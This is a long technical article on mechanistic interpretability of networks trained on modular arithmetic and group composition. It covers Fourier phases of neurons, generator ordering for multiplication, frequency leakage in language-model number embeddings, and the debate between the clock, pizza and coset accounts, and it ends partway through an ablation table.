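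The separate magnitudes mostly reflect how the network was trained. Weight decay favours the split with the smallest total squared weight, which for tied weights is α = β with ReLU and α = √2·β with the quadratic activation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* instead gives each neuron a separate scaling factor and keeps all the weight vectors at length 1. A pure cosine in such a network with p = 15 always has a magnitude of 0.37, however strongly the neuron affects the answer, so the product must include the scaling factor.

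A quadratic neuron also has an ambiguous input phase. Reversing the signs of all its input weights adds 180 degrees to φ but leaves the output unchanged, because (−z)² = z². Any test of whether the phases in a quadratic network are uniform should therefore use 2φ. ReLU neurons do not have this ambiguity, since reversing the signs of their input weights makes them active on different pairs.

### The frequency at half the modulus

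When the modulus p is even, the wave at the highest frequency, p/2, alternates between two values. Its coefficient has no sine part, so the phase can only be 0 or 180 degrees.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* shows this in a task equivalent to addition modulo 30. Of the 15 nonzero frequencies, 14 behave as usual. Neurons that learned the other one had real coefficients, so each had a random sign instead of a random phase.

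An analyst needs to treat this frequency separately in three calculations:

- The height of the wave is |c_k|/p, not 2|c_k|/p. The usual formula doubles the height and makes the frequency's contribution to the total power twice as large as it should be.
- Alignment becomes a rule about signs. The output sign has to equal the product of the two input signs, so with tied weights it is always positive.
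- With tied weights, 2φ is always a full turn or zero. The average of exp(2iφ) is therefore 1 for this group, and it will fail any test for evenly spread phases.

### Multiplication needs a different order

For multiplication modulo a prime, the DFT is not useful if the residues are in numerical order. The right order is the successive powers of a generator, a number whose powers run through all the nonzero residues. For p = 7 and the generator 3, the powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If we number the places in this list from 0, multiplying two residues adds their places. For example, 3 is at place 1 and 6 is at place 3. Their product, 18, leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, and 4 is at place 4.

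If we list the nonzero residues modulo a prime p as successive powers of a generator, each residue's position is its discrete logarithm. Multiplication modulo p then becomes addition modulo p − 1, so we can read a neuron's frequency and phase as before, using a DFT of length p − 1 instead of p. The list omits zero because zero is not a power of the generator. The output weights need the same order as the input weights.

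Using numerical order has led to a wrong conclusion in print. Furuta and colleagues reported that a transformer trained on multiplication "employs all the frequencies equally". *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this finding to numerical order. In its transformer, with p = 113, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 percent of their activity's power at one frequency in generator order, but none did in numerical order. Further networks at ten primes from 59 to 113 had only 4 to 7 key frequencies each.

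A classical result about Gauss sums explains why the wrong order gives such a flat spectrum. At p = 113, if a list of weights forms a perfect cosine in generator order, no frequency holds more than 3.6 percent of the power in numerical order. For random weights, the largest share averages 8 percent. A spectrum flatter than noise therefore suggests that the weights have structure in some other order.

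The result may also explain why Furuta and colleagues found mostly cosines and few sines. In generator order, −1 is halfway along the list, so a wave with an even frequency gives a and p − a the same weight. Because of this symmetry, the Fourier transform of the same weights in numerical order has only cosine terms. Three of the four key frequencies in *The Discrete-Log Clock* are even.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) found the same effect of ordering at p = 61, in both neural networks and a kernel-based learning method. Tables of the learned features had no recognizable pattern when arranged in numerical order but had clear stripes when arranged in generator order. The paper points out that structure in other tasks may be hard to find if nobody knows the right ordering.

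Any generator reveals the structure, but the choice of generator changes how the frequencies are numbered, just as renaming does for addition. With the generator 3, the transformer in *The Discrete-Log Clock* has key frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. With the generator 17, they would be 10, 40, 11 and 56. Frequency 56 stays the same because it is half of 112, the number of nonzero residues modulo 113. A neuron with this frequency has only two distinct input weights, one for the residues that are squares modulo 113 and one for the rest.

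### A checklist

1. Give the network a known number and check that the neuron receives the weight in the expected row. Remove rows for symbols.
2. Use the same transform for both layers, and search only the frequencies up to half the length of the list.
3. Compute D from the complex coefficients, and average it within each frequency group before pooling.
4. Compare αβ for ReLU neurons or α²β for quadratic ones, and compare ratios of frequencies between runs.
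5. If the modulus is even, or the task is multiplication, treat the frequency at half the list's length separately.
6. If the spectrum is flat, consider whether the task suggests another order.
7. Run the code on a planted cosine, a list of weights with a known frequency and phase.

The planted neuron should be slightly misaligned, because a sign error in both layers has no effect on D when D is zero. The table shows what the code would return, in degrees, with different mistakes for an example neuron with p = 23, k = 5, φ = 50 degrees and ψ = 110 degrees.

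| Code | φ | ψ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 110 | −10 |
| Both lists one place too far right | −28 | 32 | −88 |
| Input list one place too far right | −28 | 110 | −167 |
| exp(+i) in both layers | −50 | −110 | 10 |
| exp(+i) for the inputs only | −50 | 110 | 150 |
| Sines instead of cosines | 140 | −160 | 80 |
| Arguments of atan2 swapped | 40 | −20 | 100 |
| Ordinary arctangent | 50 | −70 | 170 |

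Planting a whole network, as Swaroop did, also tests the grouping and averaging.

A test with a planted cosine cannot show whether the rows of a real network are in the expected order. Researchers can check the order by rebuilding the trained network from the frequencies, magnitudes and phases, then using it to compute some sums. If the lists of input and output weights are both shifted one place to the right, the answers will be too small by 1.

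## Does the method work beyond modular addition?

The method carries over almost unchanged to tasks that combine two elements of a finite group, whose symmetry is known exactly. Researchers have also found a few strong frequencies in a recurrent network and in the way language models represent numbers. But numbers in a language model do not form a cycle, and most of the evidence from language models comes from embeddings and activity, not the weights of single neurons.

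### What the method needs

The method requires one weight for every possible input and an operation that rearranges the inputs in a known way. In modular addition, that operation is adding a constant, which shifts the whole list, changing a wave's phase but not its frequency.

A group generalizes modular addition. It is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The residues modulo p form a cyclic group under addition because repeatedly adding 1 reaches all of them.

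### Several cycles at once

The simplest extension combines several cycles. Suppose that each input is a pair (u, v), with u counted modulo 3 and v modulo 5, and that the two parts add separately. For example, (2, 4) + (2, 3) = (1, 2). A wave then has a pair of frequencies, k_1 and k_2:

cos(2π(k_1 u/3 + k_2 v/5) + φ)

The analyst puts the 15 weights in a 3-by-5 table and applies a two-dimensional DFT, which returns one complex number for each pair of frequencies. The angle of that number is the phase, and aligned neurons still have ψ = φ_1 + φ_2. Because 3 and 5 have no common factor, this group is addition modulo 15 written differently. The frequency pair (1, 1) is frequency 8 in an ordinary DFT of length 15, or equivalently 7.

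Two cycles of length 3, however, can't be reordered into addition modulo 9, because adding three copies of any pair gives (0, 0). If an analyst put the weights in one list with v changing fastest, three of the four distinct waves would look like mixtures of frequencies. When every cycle has length 2, the task is XOR, which compares two strings of bits place by place. Signs then replace phases, as they do when the frequency is half an even modulus.

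### When the order matters

In some other groups, the order in which elements are combined matters. One example is the group of six ways to rearrange three objects. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. Representing this difference requires matrices, because xy = yx for any two numbers.

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that ρ(g⋆h) = ρ(g)ρ(h), where g⋆h here means applying h and then g. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. Irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. The permutations of three objects have three:

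- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every permutation, like frequency zero.
- The sign representation assigns −1 to the three permutations that swap two objects and 1 to the other three.
- The triangle representation assigns a 2-by-2 matrix to each permutation. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, and the matrix describes that movement.

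The Fourier coefficient of a weight list θ is now a matrix of the same size as those in the representation:

coefficient at ρ = (1/|G|) Σ_g θ[g] · ρ(g⁻¹)

Here |G| is the number of elements in G, and g⁻¹ is the inverse of g. For addition modulo p, ρ(g⁻¹) is exp(−i w_k j), so the formula gives c_k/p. This transform also loses no information, and the six weights become 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 coefficients.

For example, we can put A at the top of the triangle, B at the lower left and C at the lower right, and draw an arrow at 40 degrees. We then apply each permutation to the arrow and measure how far the result points towards 10 degrees. This gives six weights, one for each permutation.

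| Permutation | Movement of the triangle | New angle of the arrow | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 40° | 0.87 |
| A to B, B to C, C to A | Rotation by 120° | 160° | −0.87 |
| A to C, C to B, B to A | Rotation by 240° | 280° | 0.00 |
| Swap B and C | Reflection through A | 140° | −0.64 |
| Swap A and C | Reflection through B | 20° | 0.98 |
| Swap A and B | Reflection through C | 260° | −0.34 |

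All the power of these weights is in the triangle representation. Their coefficient also has rank one, so one starting arrow and one measuring direction determine it up to its size. A general 2-by-2 coefficient gives one cosine for the three rotations and another for the three reflections. The coefficient has rank one exactly when the two cosines have the same height, as they do here.

### One representation per neuron

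*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026) proves that training produces weights of this kind for any finite group. The proof uses the same set-up as the paper's experiment modulo 15, with a quadratic activation, separate weights for the two inputs, and weight vectors of fixed length that start in random directions. With probability 1 over the starting weights, every neuron ends up with a single nontrivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. At this representation, the Fourier coefficients of all three weight lists are matrices of rank one, and the output coefficient is a positive multiple of the second input coefficient times the first.

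Two similar relations express each input coefficient through the other two coefficients. For real representations such as the triangle, they imply that three directions, a, b and c, describe an aligned neuron. Apart from their sizes, the weights are

θ_1[g] = a · ρ(g)c

θ_2[h] = c · ρ(h)b

ξ[j] = a · ρ(j)b

where the dot measures how far one arrow points along another. The two input lists share the inner direction c, and the output list keeps the outer directions a and b.

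Squaring the neuron's input shows why this helps. The cross term contains (a · ρ(g)c)(c · ρ(h)b). If many neurons have the same a and b but their directions c are spread evenly, the average of this product is proportional to a · ρ(g)ρ(h)b, which equals a · ρ(g⋆h)b. This has the same form as the output weight for the correct answer. If a and b are also spread evenly, the total logit for answer j is proportional to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(g⋆h⋆j⁻¹). For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the correct answer, 0 for three wrong answers and −1 for the other two.

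Phase addition is the one-dimensional case of the matrix relation. In a commutative group, where the order of combining elements does not matter, every irreducible representation represents each element by a single complex number. All nonzero coefficients therefore have rank one, and the matrix relation reduces to ψ = φ_1 + φ_2.

The proof treats training as gradient ascent on the correct answer's average lead. Resting points with several representations or a higher rank are unstable, or attract only exceptional starting weights. Like the paper's proof that phases become uniform, the theorem relies on an approximation for small logits. However, training on the exact loss stays close to the approximate path for any fixed period if the neurons' contributions start small enough. The paper does not prove that the directions spread evenly in noncommutative groups.

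The main experiment used a noncommutative group of 21 elements with three one-dimensional and two three-dimensional irreducible representations. In the 20 neurons shown, nearly all the power was in one representation and its conjugate. The coefficient matrices came to satisfy the alignment relations and approached rank one, as their second-largest singular value shrank towards zero relative to the largest. The network reached perfect accuracy. Researchers dispute which algorithm such networks run.

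The power share needs a different baseline here. For permutations of three objects, random weights have on average 80 percent of their variance in the triangle representation, because that representation has four of the five coefficients other than the mean. The pair of three-dimensional representations in the 21-element group has 90 percent by chance. A high share is therefore weak evidence, and rank and alignment are more informative.

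The same head start affects what networks learn. When the paper's networks trained on permutations of four objects, more neurons learned high-dimensional representations than one-dimensional ones, even though a one-dimensional representation can produce a larger average lead with weights of the same length.

### A recurrent network

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, after each one. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network with 256 hidden neurons on 30 percent of the sums modulo 113. The same six frequencies, 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54, dominated the embedding, the unembedding and the hidden state after every token. The final hidden state contained cosines and sines of w_k(x + y), with fitting errors under 2 percent.

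Rangamani also split the unembedding matrix into its singular vectors. Only 12 of them accounted for most of the matrix. They formed six pairs, each with one dominant frequency, presumably because a frequency needs both a cosine and a sine.

Removing any one of the six frequencies from the unembedding left at least 99.4 percent of answers correct. Removing three lowered accuracy to 87.3 percent, removing four lowered it to 28.3 percent, and removing all six lowered it to chance. The network therefore used these frequencies but had more than it needed.

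This network used tanh, which is an odd function, and the one-layer networks of Wang and colleagues generalized badly with it. The equals sign may explain the difference, because it adds a constant c to each neuron's input, and tanh(z + c) has an even part.

Rangamani analysed whole matrices and hidden states, not the phases of single neurons. A neuron's two input phases can still be read, because when y arrives the neuron receives one number that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. But it has no fixed list of output weights from which to read an output phase, because its output passes through another tanh step before it reaches the logits.

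### Waves in language models' numbers

Many language models have a separate token for each small whole number, so an analyst can put the embedding vectors of these tokens in numerical order and apply the DFT along the list. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this for the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where the period is the number of steps in one cycle.

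After further training on addition, the model got 99.7 percent of sums right. To test whether it used the waves, Zhou and colleagues took what its layers added to the number logits and removed either the low frequencies or the high ones, which have at least 50 cycles over the range.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
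| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. The low frequencies therefore give the approximate size of the answer, and the high frequencies help to pick out the exact number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They described the internal state for each number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J and replaced the new number's internal state with the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for inserting the original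 number's actual state and 6.1 for a general-purpose approximation with as many dimensions as the helix.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months, even though months form a cycle of 12 and so might seem better suited to the DFT. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February. The addition step uses waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When Feucht and colleagues changed these waves to encode a different sum, the model tended to give the corresponding month, although they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal.

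They traced most of this step to 28 neurons in one layer. Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons lowered it only to 86 percent. An analyst who had searched for waves with a period of 12 at this point would have missed the mechanism, because the computation did not share the question's symmetry.

### Periods that do not fit the range

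A DFT of N numbers tests only waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the list. This is no restriction for residues, because position p is position 0 again. The numbers in a language model are a section of an endless line, so a wave of period 10 fits only if N is a multiple of 10. Otherwise its power leaks into other frequencies, as it does when a list of residues has an extra row. If the wave completes δ cycles more or fewer than the nearest whole number, that frequency keeps a share of about

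(sin(πδ)/(πδ))²

The next table applies this to the 521 numbers that Zhou and colleagues used.

| Period | Cycles over 521 numbers | Power left at the nearest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.1 | 97% |
| 5 | 104.2 | 88% |
| 2.5 | 208.4 | 57% |
| 2 | 260.5 | 81% |

Period 2 keeps more than the formula gives for δ = 0.5, because its two nearest frequencies, 260 and 261, are equivalent and count as one.

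Leakage can hide a peak completely. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a peak at period 2 in GPT-J when they transformed 360 numbers but not when they transformed 361. With 361 numbers, a wave of period 2 completes 180.5 cycles, so its largest coefficient is 36 percent smaller. Their later tests showed that the model uses this period.

A steady trend causes a different problem by putting most of the variance at frequency 1, as in the earlier example of weights that rise in a straight line. This happens because the DFT treats the last number as a neighbour of the first. Low-frequency peaks are therefore hard to interpret when a representation also grows with the size of the number.

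Analysts can reduce both problems by subtracting a fitted line and choosing a range whose length is a multiple of the expected periods, such as 0 to 999. They can also fit cosines and sines of chosen periods directly, as the helix does, but they must first guess which periods matter.

### Peaks without an addition mechanism

Even a sharp peak that fits the range may have nothing to do with addition. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including simple word embeddings that cannot add. The peaks also appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

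Fu and colleagues then trained models with 300 million parameters on the same text. In a transformer, a linear classifier could usually recover a number's last digit from its embedding, scoring 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the classifier did no better than chance, even though the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 and its harmonics than the transformer's.

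This is possible because the power measures how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, not how much numbers with the same last digit differ from one another. For example, suppose a one-dimensional embedding represents each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. Its spectrum has a strong peak at period 10, but 19, 28 and 37 all get the value 10, so nobody can recover the last digit from the embedding.

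In another experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often each number appeared overall. The peaks remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. How often each number appears is therefore enough to produce the peaks, but not a usable last digit, which depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

Tokenization, the way a model splits text into tokens, can also create modular structure. If a model splits nine-digit numbers into groups of three digits, each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. Transformers trained on such sums developed Fourier spectra with clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and a classifier could recover the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the sums fitted into a single token, the spectra varied with the random seed and the training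 algorithm. In base 15, a classifier could instead recover the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

### Aligned phases in a language model's neurons

No published study appears to have shown, neuron by neuron, that output phases equal the sum of input phases in a language model. A neuron in a middle layer has no fixed input weight for each number, because its input depends on the earlier layers and the rest of the prompt, so researchers usually fit waves to its activity instead. Models that split numbers into single digits also don't have a token for each number.

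Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted cosines, including their phases, to the inputs of 4,587 neurons in GPT-J. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75 percent of the performance. A neuron's direct effect on the number logits often had the same period as its input, but was too irregular for a simple cosine, so the effect's phase is hard to define.

The closest result comes from Feucht and colleagues. Each of their 28 neurons writes to the pair of directions that encodes the cosine and sine of its own period. In their examples, when they scaled each neuron's output vector by its activity and added the vectors for one period, the total pointed towards the correct sum. This shows that the neurons work as a group, but individual neurons could still be misaligned.

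These neurons would allow a more direct test. Each multiplies a gate value, after it has passed through the activation function SiLU, by a second number called the up value. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, the gate responds mainly to one operand and the up value to the other, at least for months, weekdays and hours. Suppose the gate before SiLU is a cosine of x with period T and phase φ_1, and the up value is a cosine of y with the same period and phase φ_2. SiLU(z) is z/2 plus an even function. Multiplying the z/2 part by the up value gives half the product of the two cosines, which contains a wave in x + y with phase φ_1 + φ_2, as the cross term does with the quadratic activation.

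Here the signal comes from the linear half of the activation function, because the neuron already multiplies its two inputs. One period-5 neuron has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and an up value that responds when the number of added hours leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. If both responses are positive, an aligned neuron would favour sums that also leave remainder 1.

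For each such neuron, an analyst could compare φ_1 + φ_2 with the angle of the output vector, then compute the mean resultant length L of the differences. With 17 neurons, random phases would give an L above 0.42 only about 5 percent of the time, so the analyst could detect strong alignment even in this small group.

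## Does a clean spectrum show which algorithm the network runs?

A clean spectrum shows that a few cosines describe the weights. This rules out many algorithms but does not show which one the network runs. To identify the algorithm, we also need to know that the network uses these cosines, how it combines them, and that little else in the weights matters.

A trained network whose weights have few frequencies may not run a proposed algorithm that would need such weights, although this is a common inference. A different algorithm might need the same weights, or the network might contain a quantity without using it. For example, in *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer to pick out one digit of a number in a given base. They found the intermediate results of the standard formula in the transformer's internal states. They also traced a causal route to the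 output from the input that specifies which digit to report, but that route did not carry those results.

### Two algorithms with the same spectrum

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms for modular addition. Both first place each number x at the point (cos wx, sin wx) on a circle, where w is w_k for a key frequency k.

The clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, and it adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. A network has the coordinates of the points but not their angles, so it has to multiply coordinates:

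cos(w(x + y)) = cos wx · cos wy − sin wx · sin wy

sin(w(x + y)) = sin wx · cos wy + cos wx · sin wy

Comparing the resulting point with the point for answer j gives the logit cos(w(x + y − j)). Attention can do some of the multiplying, because how much of one number's vector reaches the neurons can depend on the other number.

The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which requires only addition. The midpoint is

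cos(w(x − y)/2) · (cos(w(x + y)/2), sin(w(x + y)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, 0 and 2, 11 and 3, and 9 and 5 all sum to 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. The lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices, which give the algorithm its name.

The network has to treat both ends of a line alike, and absolute values do this. If the midpoint has the coordinates (m_1, m_2), then

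|m_1| − |m_2| ≈ |cos(w(x − y)/2)| · cos(w(x + y))

(|m_1 + m_2| − |m_1 − m_2|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(x − y)/2)| · sin(w(x + y))

Both follow from |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is accurate to within 0.17. The logit is then the clock's logit multiplied by |cos(w(x − y)/2)|. A group of ReLU neurons whose output phases are twice their input phases produces the same result with many absolute values instead of four.

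The pizza algorithm's signal is weak for inputs about half a cycle apart because their midpoint is near the centre. On a clock face, 10 and 4 add up to 2, and 9 and 3 add up to 0, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

Both algorithms need cosines in the input and output weights, at the same few frequencies. Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always attends equally to both numbers. To measure how clean the embeddings were, they took the largest share of power at any single frequency in each of the first four principal components, the directions in which the embedding vectors vary most, and averaged the four shares. The average was about 99.8 percent for both transformers.

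### Tests that separate the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues found that these two transformers behaved very differently despite their equally clean embeddings.

One test in "The Clock and the Pizza" measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on x − y. For each difference, the analyst takes the standard deviation of the correct logits among all pairs with that difference. The distance irrelevance is the average of these standard deviations divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is low for a network that runs the pizza algorithm, because its correct logits vary with the difference, and high for one that runs the clock algorithm.

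Another test, gradient symmetry, compares the gradients of the logit for answer j with respect to the embeddings of x and y. In a pizza, the logit depends only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, so the gradients are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. In a clock, the gradient for x points at angle w(j − y) and the gradient for y points at angle w(j − x). Their cosine similarity is therefore cos(w(x − y)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

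| Test | Expected for a pizza | Expected for a clock | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | Below 0.4 | Above 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The constant-attention transformer matches the pizza algorithm on both tests. The other network is closer to the clock algorithm, but its gradient symmetry of 0.33 is too high for a pure clock.

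Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embedding to a single circle. The constant-attention transformer then got 32.8 percent of answers right and failed completely at certain values of x − y, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. The other transformer's accuracy did not depend on x − y. With three circles, the constant-attention transformer reached 91.4 percent accuracy and the other reached 100 percent.

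They then trained many transformers whose attention was a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed from pizza to clock, and in wider networks this change came at a higher share. But the architecture doesn't reliably show which algorithm a network runs either, since a transformer of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention scored as a pizza on both tests.

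Most of the transformers did not have clean embeddings. Only 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers reached an average power share of 99.5 percent. In the other networks, the embeddings could form lines or more complicated curves.

Logits can also point to the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues studied transformers with constant attention, which cannot multiply the way the clock algorithm does. The clock formula still fitted the transformers' logits better because of the secondary waves.

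### One algorithm for both?

In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues proposed that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all run an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. At p = 91, a neuron with frequency 13 has the same weight for all numbers in a coset, which is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder modulo 7.

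A neuron's wave groups the residues even when the modulus is prime and there are no useful cosets. At p = 23 and frequency 5, adding 14 to a residue moves it 1/23 of a cycle along the wave, because 5 · 14 = 70 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. The residues 18, 9, 0, 14 and 5 are therefore neighbours on the wave and have similar weights. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the network outputs the answer where these sets overlap.

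They supported this with networks of one to four layers, trained with many settings. In most settings, they could replace the first-layer neurons with fitted cosines without losing accuracy. For deeper layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves in x + y. With a modulus of 66, the networks learned frequencies that share a factor with 66 more often than others, and these frequencies produce exact cosets.

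However, this evidence cannot show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The central theorem assumes that neurons have cosine weights, and according to the paper, all such neurons satisfy it. A network with a clean spectrum therefore fits the proposed algorithm almost automatically. McCracken and colleagues describe the algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, so accepting it does not settle which implementation a network uses.

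A follow-up by several of the same researchers makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. Their argument depends on phases. Suppose that each neuron in a frequency group receives

cos(wx + φ_1) + cos(wy + φ_2)

If φ_1 = φ_2 in every neuron, the group's input depends only on the two coordinates of the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the group's input contains all four coordinates of the original points. Neither input includes the cos(w(x + y)) that the neurons would receive after the clock algorithm's multiplication.

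To test this, they examined the neurons' inputs in a pizza network and a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two principal components explained over 99 percent of the variance within a frequency group, which matches the pizza algorithm. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. They compared the resulting distributions using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.02 to 0.03 between transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, but 0.17 to 0.21 between either type and networks with separate input weights.

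Still, the same paper contains evidence of a real difference between the two kinds of transformer. Their gradient symmetry differed by 0.78 when measured with the same statistic, although some individual networks could not be classified. Some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also received a wave in x + y, so their attention did some multiplying. Together with the gradient symmetry of 0.33, this suggests that many supposed clocks are mostly pizzas with some clock-like multiplication.

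Researchers have not agreed on this. In October 2026, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still described Nanda and colleagues' transformer as a clock.

### Representation matrices or cosets?

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that combine permutations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that these networks turn two permutations g and h into representation matrices, multiply the matrices, and score each answer j by the trace of ρ(g⋆h⋆j⁻¹). They measured how well irreducible representations explained the weights and logits, and confirmed their account by removing parts of the network.

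Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on permutations of five and six objects. They found weights that depend on which coset a permutation belongs to, and proposed an algorithm that doesn't multiply matrices. McCracken and colleagues, who favour this account, say the two studies used identical training conditions.

A coset here can be the set of all permutations that send a given object to a given place. If h sends B to A's place and g sends whatever is in A's place to C's place, then h followed by g sends B to C's place. For three objects, only two of the six permutations do this, and a second fact of the same kind identifies which one is h followed by g.

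The two accounts can describe the same neuron. In the triangle representation, the first weight list of an aligned neuron is a · ρ(g)c. If c points to corner A and a points to 10 degrees, the weight depends only on where g sends A:

| Where g sends A | Permutations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | No change; swap B and C | 0.17 |
| B | Rotation by 120°; swap A and B | −0.94 |
| C | Rotation by 240°; swap A and C | 0.77 |

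All the power is in the triangle representation, as the matrix account predicts, and the weights are constant on cosets, as the coset account predicts. When c points to 40 degrees, as in the earlier example, all the power is still in the triangle representation, but the six weights are all different. Measuring the power therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, but measuring the directions c can. If the directions are spread evenly over all angles, the neurons together approximate a matrix product. If they cluster at the corners, the coset account also fits.

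*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two accounts in this way. It describes neurons with representation matrices, but the vectors in the weights come from a finite set that the matrices only rearrange, like the three corner directions, so each vector corresponds to a coset. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, but their experiments cover only modular addition.

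### The objection to Gromov's formula

In December 2024, Yip and colleagues argued that Gromov had shown only that the trained weights were roughly single-frequency. They wrote that establishing that his networks used his formula and not a different algorithm "would require significantly more validation".

This understates Gromov's evidence, since he also found that the phases roughly satisfied his constraint, which cannot be determined from the power shares. But the main point still holds, because a rough match does not establish what the unmatched part of the weights does.

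Yip and colleagues got the further evidence from their own transformers, which used ReLU instead of Gromov's quadratic activation. It consists of the doubled phases, the integral approximation with its error bounds, and the repetition across random seeds. These checks also changed the account, because they showed that the small secondary waves affect the logits.

Gromov's networks would be easier to check because their activation is quadratic. One can expand the output of the fitted cosines exactly and compare the predicted logits with the network's own for all p² input pairs. A close match would show that the part of the weights the cosines don't fit has little effect on the logits.

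Four kinds of evidence beyond a clean spectrum can help show which algorithm the network runs. From weakest to strongest, they are rebuilding the network from its cosines, keeping or removing frequencies, changing only the phases, and proving accuracy from the weights.

### Rebuilding the network from its cosines

If a network made only of the fitted cosines still gives the right answers, the fit contains enough information to do the task. Swaroop's trained networks passed this test with almost no loss of accuracy.

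Swaroop's rebuilt networks did well even when the originals had only memorized their training data, so a rebuilt network can run an algorithm that its original does not yet run successfully. Testing a rebuilt network's accuracy also cannot distinguish the pizza account from the coset account, since both describe the same cosines. Comparing all the logits of the original and rebuilt networks is more informative than comparing their accuracy.

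### Keeping and removing frequencies

Removing a frequency tests whether the network depends on it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) did this in networks with p = 31, two layers of 256 ReLU neurons and separate input weights.

One experiment compared backpropagation using the Adam optimizer with a variant that rescales the gradients of the first-layer neurons' input weights to the same length before Adam uses them. The rescaling keeps a neuron from learning slowly because its gradient is small. It raised the effective number of first-layer neurons, calculated from the sizes of the output weights, from about 154 to 254. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

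The researchers ranked the 15 frequencies by their total power in the first layer's input weights. They then kept or removed the top few and measured accuracy on unseen pairs. As a control, they did the same with 20 random draws of frequencies for each network. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Learning rule | Change | 2 frequencies | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
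| Ordinary | Keep top | 23 | 57 | 86 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary | Keep random | 10 | 21 | 40 | 58 | 76 | 90 |
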